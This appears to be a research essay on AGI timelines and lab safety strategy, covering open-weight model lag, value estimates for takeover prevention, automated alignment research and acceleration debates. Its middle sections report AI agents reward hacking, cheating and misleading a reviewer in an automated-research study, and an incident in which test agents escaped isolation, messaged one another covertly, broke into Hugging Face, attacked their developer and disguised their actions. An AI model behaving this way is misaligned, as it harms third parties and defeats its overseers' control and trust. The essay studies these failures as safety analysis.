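*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a public proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gaps may be larger, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

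Most other estimates are somewhat higher. In September, Mozilla, which advocates open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as The Decoder reported in July in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A later estimate from the research institute Epoch AI put the gap in those skills at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

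Any such figure depends partly on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Some evidence suggests a much closer race. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, with 81.1 points to 83.4, down from 15% earlier in the year (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). But in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a broader index from Artificial Analysis, and the best American model scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* adds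 that OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between the two. A percentage gap depends heavily on how well a test separates strong models, so the lag in months is probably a better guide.

Chips are the main reason to expect the lag to last through 2027. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's abundant electricity and large pool of engineers cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 25 times as fast as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at low-precision calculations. Chinese labs may also have relied on *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one, though several deny it. A lab can follow closely this way but would struggle to overtake the model it was copying.

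A lag of three to seven months makes a Chinese lab unlikely to reach AGI first in 2027 unless the American labs slow down. If progress is accelerating, the lead in capability may also be larger than the lag in days suggests. A reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay on what researchers should do if AGI is near, noted that models 90 days apart could come to differ as much as GPT-2 and GPT-4. Most of this doesn't apply to 2035, because China might be able to build a competitive chip industry in nine years.

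The American labs are much closer to one another. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's capabilities index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. If AGI arrives in 2027, it is therefore reasonable to be confident that an American lab would build it, but not that any particular one would. Someone whose work changes only Anthropic has to multiply its benefit by the chance that Anthropic would build AGI, which is perhaps a quarter or a third. The benefit of a safeguard that every leading lab adopts needs almost no such reduction.

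### If the decisive method comes from outside

Today's labs could also lose their lead if AGI needs a method they don't have. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that large language models (LLMs) can become AGI. If they are right, a university group or start-up might find the missing method, and years of effort to reform Anthropic or OpenAI would have gone into the wrong companies.

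Scott Alexander discusses the need for a new method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is mainly arguing that it wouldn't put AGI far in the future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. A formula that reproduces his figures is

chance of a successor within *t* years = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer, the design behind LLMs, is nine years old. The chance of an equally important advance is therefore 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. He thinks such advances will probably come sooner than this, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

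The same formula gives only a 10% chance of a successor to the transformer within one year. A new method is therefore a minor threat to today's labs if AGI arrives in 2027, but a serious one if it arrives in 2035.

Alexander also gives a reason to think today's labs would survive the change. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the labs have already done that. Any frontier lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. An inventor without those resources would have to raise a lot of money or sell to someone who had the computing power.

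This reply works best if the method is public and needs so much computing power that a small company can't use it alone. Alexander also expects frontier labs to avoid risky new methods while LLMs keep improving, which would give an outsider time. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT, even though it was then a far smaller company and did not have the most computing power.

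Even if a lab adopted the new method first, some of its safety work might no longer apply. It would keep its security, its staff and its arrangements with outside evaluators, but it could not monitor the new system's written reasoning if the system didn't produce any. Forethought suggests that current methods may be unusually safe, because models trained on human text learn a lot about human values. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. The lab would then be no less likely to build AGI, but it could reduce the risk by less.

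### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

The expression for the value of lab efforts treats a percentage point of risk as equally valuable at every date. Forethought doesn't, because avoiding disaster is worth more if the future that follows is better. It distinguishes two ways to do good:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one.
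- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup is one example.

The two researchers each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them to compare the value of the future across arrival dates. The table gives both researchers' figures. Each probability is conditional on AI not having taken over and on the conditions in the rows above it being met.

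| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly all resources | 76%; 80.1% | 80%; 86.5% | 75%; 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97%; 98.5% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%; 16% | 65%; 19.5% | 55%; 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain over their differences | 50%; 34.5% | 55%; 41.6% | 40%; 40.1% |
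| Product | 0.21; 0.044 | 0.27; 0.068 | 0.16; 0.042 |

The researchers disagree almost fivefold about how good the future is likely to be, mostly because of the third row. They agree more closely about how the dates compare. A future without takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, depending on the researcher, which the note rounds to 30–50%. The 2027 world is worse mainly because early automation raises the risk that a few people seize power. The 2045 world is the worst or close to it, mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. The note values the 2045 world at 0.14 on the first researcher's estimates, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16, which reduces that researcher's gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

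Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this larger reduction, because skilled people would be scarce and fewer governments and donors would have had time to take up the problem. Donors are less likely to achieve it, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before anyone had trained new researchers or set up new organisations. With more time, they might also be able to hire large numbers of trustworthy AI workers.

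The note concludes that work against takeover probably has the highest leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Within that range, direct work is most effective on the shorter timelines and money on the longer ones. Trajectory work is probably most effective if automation takes more than ten years, because society is then more likely to avoid takeover and benefit from a better trajectory.

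The authors call this a rough research note and several of its numbers "illegible guesses". They are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Before making the estimates, they thought the future would probably look best on longer timelines. They changed their minds partly because of China's growing influence, and say the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured 2027. A reader who thinks Chinese leadership would do less harm should give more weight to 2045.

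Which projects are worth starting also depends on the current date. Two to ten years from January 2026 is 2028 to 2036, so the note's earliest scenario was already at the edge of that range. By December 2026, someone who expected automation by the end of 2027 had about a year left. An 18-month project might have been worth starting when the note came out, but one started now would finish too late for that scenario.

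### Arguments for early, late and mixed effort

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, gives two reasons to concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives early. First, people have a better idea of what will help in that case, since AGI will probably resemble current systems. Second, returns diminish as more people work on a problem, and AI safety may receive many times as much work if AGI comes late. If returns are logarithmic, for example, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 1,000 person-years as when it is 10,000.

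He also says that some strategies multiply effort, which is a reason to favour later dates. A researcher who spends three years training ten others contributes nothing if AGI arrives in two years, but may contribute ten careers' worth of work if it arrives in twenty.

Another argument for preparing for early AGI is that a wrong guess is easier to correct. Someone who prepares for 2027 and turns out to be wrong can move on to longer projects in 2028, but someone who prepares for 2045 cannot recover the lost time if AGI arrives in 2027. Still, the delay does some harm, because some long projects need to start now even if they won't produce results until the 2040s.

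Effort does the most good where the outcome is still open. People who agree on when AGI is likely to arrive can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which dates deserve the most effort, because they disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely overall will probably place most of the danger in worlds where AGI comes before society is prepared, and so should focus on early arrival. Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that early AGI would almost certainly kill everyone may see more hope in late arrival and should put more effort there.

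Donors face a similar choice between spending now and investing for later. A simple model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* supports spending faster if AGI is likely to arrive sooner. In the model, donors should spend at most about 3% of their money a year on safety research if the median date for AGI is around 2050, and 5% a year in the first decade if the median is a decade away. But the model assumes that money turns into research instantly and that money left after AGI arrives still has value. In an earlier version that counted only the risk of extinction, donors should spend much more, and under some conditions everything. The finding that shorter timelines favor faster spending is therefore more reliable than the 5% figure, and the model's results don't cover a median of one or two years.

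*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a research programme that would take people decades may be worth starting now, because AI agents could finish it. People will have to tell those agents what to work on, which is easier if somebody has already clarified the problem. A half-finished theory could serve as a prompt, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research matters. The argument applies especially to theories of how rational agents behave, which have few immediate uses.

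If this is right, the sequential steps Soares worries about need not take 25 calendar years. But the agents must be trustworthy enough to do the work, and people must be able to check the results. One reader thought short timelines still made long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from monitoring current models or working on policy. The reader also warned that a mistaken theory could misdirect the agents.

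Other readers disagreed about who would direct the agents. One expected lab leaders to decide, and not to pursue theories they didn't respect. Another replied that no lab stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders could use public models for whatever work they liked. A third answered that labs would still have far more computing power and might use most of it to speed up their own research. If so, someone inside a lab who can persuade it to assign a thousand agents to alignment may achieve more than an outsider with a better theory. This is another reason early arrival could make access to today's labs more valuable.

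Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues for planning for a broad range of dates. Forecasters disagree by decades, so anyone who plans for only one date is likely to be wrong. People needn't divide their time equally between dates, though. Someone who already works on security at a frontier lab is well placed to help if AGI comes in 2027, while a student may not be able to contribute much until the 2030s, so the two can do different work even if they share a forecast.

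### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

A single lab can also prepare for a range of dates. Shah and colleagues want Google DeepMind to do this with an "anytime" plan, a term borrowed from computer science. An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one the longer it runs. Similarly, a lab would always have a plan that used the best techniques available so far, and would keep improving it until AGI arrived.

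The following invented example compares an anytime plan with a research programme that produces nothing for fifteen years but then works much better. It uses the same chance of each arrival date (*p*) and the same chance that the lab builds AGI (*q*) as the first example of how to value lab efforts.

| AGI arrives in | p | q | Risk cut by the anytime plan | Risk cut by the long programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
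| 2 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 point | 0 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 points | 0 |
| 20 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 points | 8 points |

The anytime plan lowers risk by an expected 1.35 points and the long programme by 0.72. The long programme does badly partly because the lab will probably have lost its lead by the time the research is ready. If the lab published its research and whoever built AGI used it, *q* would no longer matter, and the reductions would be 2.7 points for the anytime plan and 2.4 for the long programme. With a published theory and a 60% chance that AGI is twenty years away, the long programme would lower risk more than the anytime plan. Companies that expect to lead for only a few years therefore have good reason to prefer an anytime plan for their own systems, while a university or foundation may do better to fund theory that anyone can use.

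Someone still has to decide when to use an anytime plan, and Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms suggests that the moment may not be obvious. DeepMind's version is also tied to current training methods, so a new method could make parts of it obsolete just when the lab needed them. A lab also has to install its safeguards fast enough to keep up with progress. If that takes four months and a new generation of models arrives every month, the plan isn't ready. The lab could check its speed by rehearsing the plan and timing the installation of each safeguard.

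## How much safety work can be finished in a short time

An anytime plan reduces risk only through the work a lab has finished when AGI arrives. Labs can do a lot of good even on the shortest timelines if a year of work can cut the risk appreciably, but they will hardly reduce it if the important work takes decades. Some kinds of safety work take much less time than others.

### Work that takes months and work that may take years

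Work on security, testing, monitoring and incident response can help almost immediately. A lab can cut its test machines off from the internet in a day, and a program that reads AI agents' reasoning can start catching problems as soon as the lab turns it on. Engineers know roughly what to build, and hiring more of them usually helps.

Nobody knows when other safety work will be finished. One example is *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could reliably read a model's goals from its internals, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour. Finding an alignment method that keeps working in far more capable systems may be even harder, since nobody can yet test a method on such systems.

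The two kinds of work deal with different dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if labs do neither, with half coming from systems that good security and monitoring could stop and half from systems that could evade them. Even perfect security and monitoring would cut the risk only to 10%. MIRI's researchers would probably attribute nearly all the risk to systems that could evade these measures. Someone who expects AGI to resemble today's models might attribute most of it to systems that the measures could stop.

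Fast work may also make the slow work possible, as in Hobbhahn's plan to monitor the first AI researchers while they work on alignment.

### The hope that AI will do the research

Models already help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on whether they can help alignment researchers as much. Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This resembles the problem people may one day face in supervising AI more capable than themselves.

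A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open-weight models. They included deception (stating something the model privately knows to be false), sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and *reward hacking* (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents worked on one failure at a time:

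1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five research agents each chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before they saw any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used data from the tests.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
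5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model's benchmark result from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

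The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

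For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it was luck. Averages can exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. Yet the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer test would give people the same chips and the same number of attempts.

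Even so, each agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they train on. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is the closest the study comes to a model aligning its successor. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

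### What the study leaves untested

The agents always had a score to improve, but a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so they would have nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too rare or minor to measure in today's models and still become dangerous in a later one. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how labs make models better at working as agents.

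The study also didn't test a researcher cleverer than its checkers. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide anything. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. The reviewer could usually recognise cheating because the agents wrote about it in their reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

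Automated safety research could mislead a lab even if the AI doing it is honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so AI might produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The lab would know it still had a problem if AI failed to find a solution, but an undetected error might lead it to go ahead in the belief that the problem was solved. This false assurance could leave the lab taking more risk than if it had done no such research.

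Testing can also be slow, because some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each of the 150 attempts took three days and five agents shared them, the search would take three months instead of two days. A lab could run all 150 at once, but then the agents could not learn from one another, which seems to matter. In one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents couldn't see each other's results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

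The study is good evidence that labs can now fix known, measurable failures in days, at least in small models. It provides much less evidence about whether AI can shorten the slow work, since nobody can reliably measure how well a method will work in a far stronger system.

### The Hugging Face incident

Events at OpenAI a month earlier had shown how badly a lab could handle a known failure. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

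METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them, including about 700 that joined the attack, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

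OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | A team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a hacking test | Staff traced the alert to the test but advised that they need not stop it |
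| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service after gaining administrator access to it | Staff repaired the service and restarted hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Responded to an alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. The alert that led to the discovery came from the agents' later activity inside OpenAI, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

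### Poor operations or a failure of alignment?

Much of this looks like poor operations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Incident response leaders did not realize that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen it in May. The test was also badly designed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents looked for a way to cheat when faced with a task that may have been impossible.

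OpenAI could fix some of this quickly. On 20 July it blocked the test entirely and began cutting off the research environment's internet access. It has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it now expects staff to pause the work if they receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. A similar rule on 27 June would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this, and it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

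Better operations might have contained the agents, but poor operations don't explain why so many were willing to attack another company. METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own task to collect information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents made small falsifications while experimenting with ways to disguise what they had done.

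Training seems to have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent found a hidden answer, copied it and received a reward. The agents also became more likely to probe systems they had no permission to use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

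But this may still be a kind of failure that labs know how to reduce. OpenAI's agents were reward hacking, which is one of the ten failures in the August study, and they discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A comment on one investigator's post about the attack suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. Although the harm to the victim may be the same, that is less alarming than a secret plan against the system's developer.

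OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that its ordinary product instructions and software could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This is a large improvement for very little work, but it might not be enough at scale. If one agent in 50 would attack, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in 5,000, or 200 attackers among a million agents. The instructions would also have changed the agents' behavior without necessarily changing what they had learned in training.

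Anthropic's experience is a better reason to suspect a deeper problem. The company could not find a single root cause for its own, less serious incidents, and its checks before release had not detected how badly misaligned the models were. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It could write these tests only after seeing the failure, which is the same limit the automated researchers faced.

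Nobody has established how much each cause contributed. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause, and that it acknowledges one could take weeks or months. If AGI is a year away, a lab might spend a quarter of its remaining time learning why one incident happened.

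The most reasonable reading is that the agents tried to reach Hugging Face because they were poorly aligned, and that poor operations let them succeed and delayed their discovery. Labs can fix most of the operational faults in a few months, and can probably reduce this form of reward hacking in that time. The incident does not show that they can find the next failure before it causes harm.

### Amodei's extra year or two

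The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown. In his September essay, he wrote that labs could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

He would use the time for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the time would be productive mainly because current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", are capable enough to show what goes wrong. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't establish whether the study would take one year or ten, and the "year or two" is his belief rather than a calculated estimate.

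The events of 2026 best support the operational part of Amodei's claim. OpenAI changed its security and monitoring substantially in the five weeks between discovering the attack and publishing its report, although many changes were still under way. Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticizes Amodei's position, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But if this work takes only months, labs could do much of it without slowing down. They would need extra time mainly to finish the safeguards and tests for one generation of models before the next arrived.

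The rest of the claim depends on how long the slow research takes. Automated researchers could help, because a lab that held capabilities steady for a year could run thousands of experiments in that time with models it already knew how to monitor. By the estimate above, it could complete about four searches of 150 attempts each if every attempt took three days, and more if it could afford more agents and chips.

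Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this would fall far short. In November, Amodei went further than he had in September and wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. Both men are relying on judgement, since nobody has ever completed this research and there is no record of how long it takes.

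The earlier example shows how much the risk depends on what safety work labs can finish in time. Half of the 20% risk came from systems that good security and monitoring could stop, and half from systems that could get around them. Suppose AGI is a year away. Without a slowdown, labs prevent half of the first kind of disaster, which lowers the total risk to 15%. With two extra years, they prevent 80% of them. Suppose also that the slow research would prevent the second kind completely if researchers finished it in time.

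| Time the slow research needs | Chance that two extra years are enough | Risk without the extra years | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5 years | 50% | 15% | 7% |
| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25 years | 8% | 15% | 11% |

On the more hopeful assumption, two years would cut the risk by more than half, which fits what Amodei wrote in September. On the less hopeful one, the risk would fall by about a quarter, mostly because of better security and monitoring. Either reduction would be very valuable if the delay had few downsides. But even a 7% risk is not "very small", so the November claim holds only if the initial risk is much lower or the research is nearly certain to finish within two years.

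Labs could collect better evidence on whether safety work carries over from one model to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures using only what researchers knew about the previous one, then checking its predictions against generations that already exist. A lab could test its safety methods in a similar way, by applying the methods it developed for a 2025 model to its newest model and counting how many old failures return after full training. If most of them stay fixed, a year of work on today's models would probably help with later ones. If they keep coming back, the lab would have to repair each model in turn, and an extra year would mostly make its existing models safer.

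## Whether safety-minded labs speed up AI development

If an extra year or two is as valuable as Amodei thinks, a lab that brings AGI closer does harm even if its safety work is good. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges the problem. The company wanted to study the most capable models, but it didn't want research motivated by safety to speed up the release of dangerous technology. The debate over how much safety-minded labs have sped up AI development is mostly about four episodes between 2019 and 2024.

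### Three kinds of speeding up

People who accuse a lab of accelerating AI may mean any of three things:

- *Earlier arrival*: AGI comes some weeks or months sooner than it would have without the lab.
- *Pressure on rivals*: other labs cut their testing, or move staff from safety to capabilities, because they fear falling behind.
- *Leaked know-how*: other developers learn how to build what the lab has built, so more of them reach the frontier.

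Advancing AI research, sharing know-how and putting pressure on rivals don't always go together. A lab that keeps its best model private and uses it for research may bring AGI closer without teaching its rivals anything. A product that only matches the competition puts pressure on rivals but reveals little. Others can also work out a technique from a very small hint. For example, GPT models write only from beginning to end, but OpenAI announced that one could insert text into the middle of a document. An outsider quickly guessed that this could be done by training the model on documents whose middle section has been moved to the end.

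### GPT-3 and the founders of Anthropic

In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Anthropic says the same team later led the training of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type.

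According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued inside OpenAI that the company should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that its most careful researchers would have time to make the model safe before anyone caught up. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. The plan depended on secrecy and delay, but the team published both the scaling laws and a paper on GPT-3, and OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in June 2020.

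Rivals were slow to react. DeepMind put more resources into language models, but Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders weren't interested. Hao concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. If she is right, the know-how leaked in 2020 but few people acted on it for two years, and the field might have moved much more slowly without OpenAI. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

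That guess is about OpenAI as a whole, though, rather than its safety-minded staff. Alec Radford had built the first GPT, and Ilya Sutskever was eager to test how far scaling would go. They might have continued without Amodei's team, perhaps with a smaller model.

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, defends early scaling as a way to avoid a *hardware overhang*. If developers hold back while chips improve, someone can later scale up suddenly, and society gets less warning. Christiano guesses that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But a company that buys more chips also encourages manufacturers to make more, which reduces the benefit, and any company in a race can use the same argument to justify scaling up.

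### Learning from human feedback

Christiano also led the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which critics say made chatbots commercially viable. He defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the debate in the comments includes the most explicit estimates of acceleration from either side.

One commenter argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set it up except Anthropic, which had many of the same people as OpenAI. The commenter thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

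Christiano replied that OpenAI could have made a similar product by training the model on examples of good conversations. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. ChatGPT attracted attention because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and people would probably have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared.

The two then estimated how much sooner the extra money would bring AGI. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano thought that increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the extra money would go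 more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

These numbers are very rough. Christiano said he hadn't thought about his much, and the commenter reported "huge uncertainty" about how much more the extra money would matter. Another participant thought the investment total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total. The $10 billion would be a fifth of that, so the effect would be larger unless the $10 billion was also too high.

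The estimates also cover ChatGPT's release as a whole. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of the impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks, but Christiano would put its share much lower. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile towards users, and the commenter took this as evidence that companies could not sell a chatbot trained without RLHF. The episode counts against Christiano's claim about example conversations, but that depends on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

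RLHF's benefits for safety also have to be weighed against any speedup it caused. Anthropic argues that RLHF was real safety research because later methods built on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF does not scale to sufficiently superhuman systems. Christiano also conceded that most of the follow-up research needed bigger models than he had expected, about 100 times bigger for some of it. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

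He thought a better argument against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all, which would apply to the earlier work on GPT-3.

### Claude in 2022 and 2024

Anthropic held back its first Claude model to avoid speeding up AI development. It trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

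If Anthropic had launched a chatbot in the middle of 2022, the AI boom might have started about six months earlier. Christiano expected that without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed AI's progress by the release of GPT-4, three and a half months later, and he estimated that ChatGPT sped up AGI by one to four weeks. If the effect grows in proportion, a boom six months earlier would have sped up AGI by roughly two to seven weeks. This assumes that Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, which nobody can know. The benefit of holding back also lasted only until another company was ready to launch.

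In a 2023 forum discussion, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a reader said an employee had described the company's aim as staying near the front of the field without leading it, to avoid making the race worse. But the reader thought that Claude, when it came out, was more advanced than anything the public could use, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up.

The dispute grew much louder in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented its largest version, Opus, as a new leader. Several people said the company's leaders had given them the impression that it would release only second-best models. Before joining, one employee had understood the policy as a commitment to think carefully about each release. In its 2023 document, Anthropic said it published little capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, which is not a promise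 about products.

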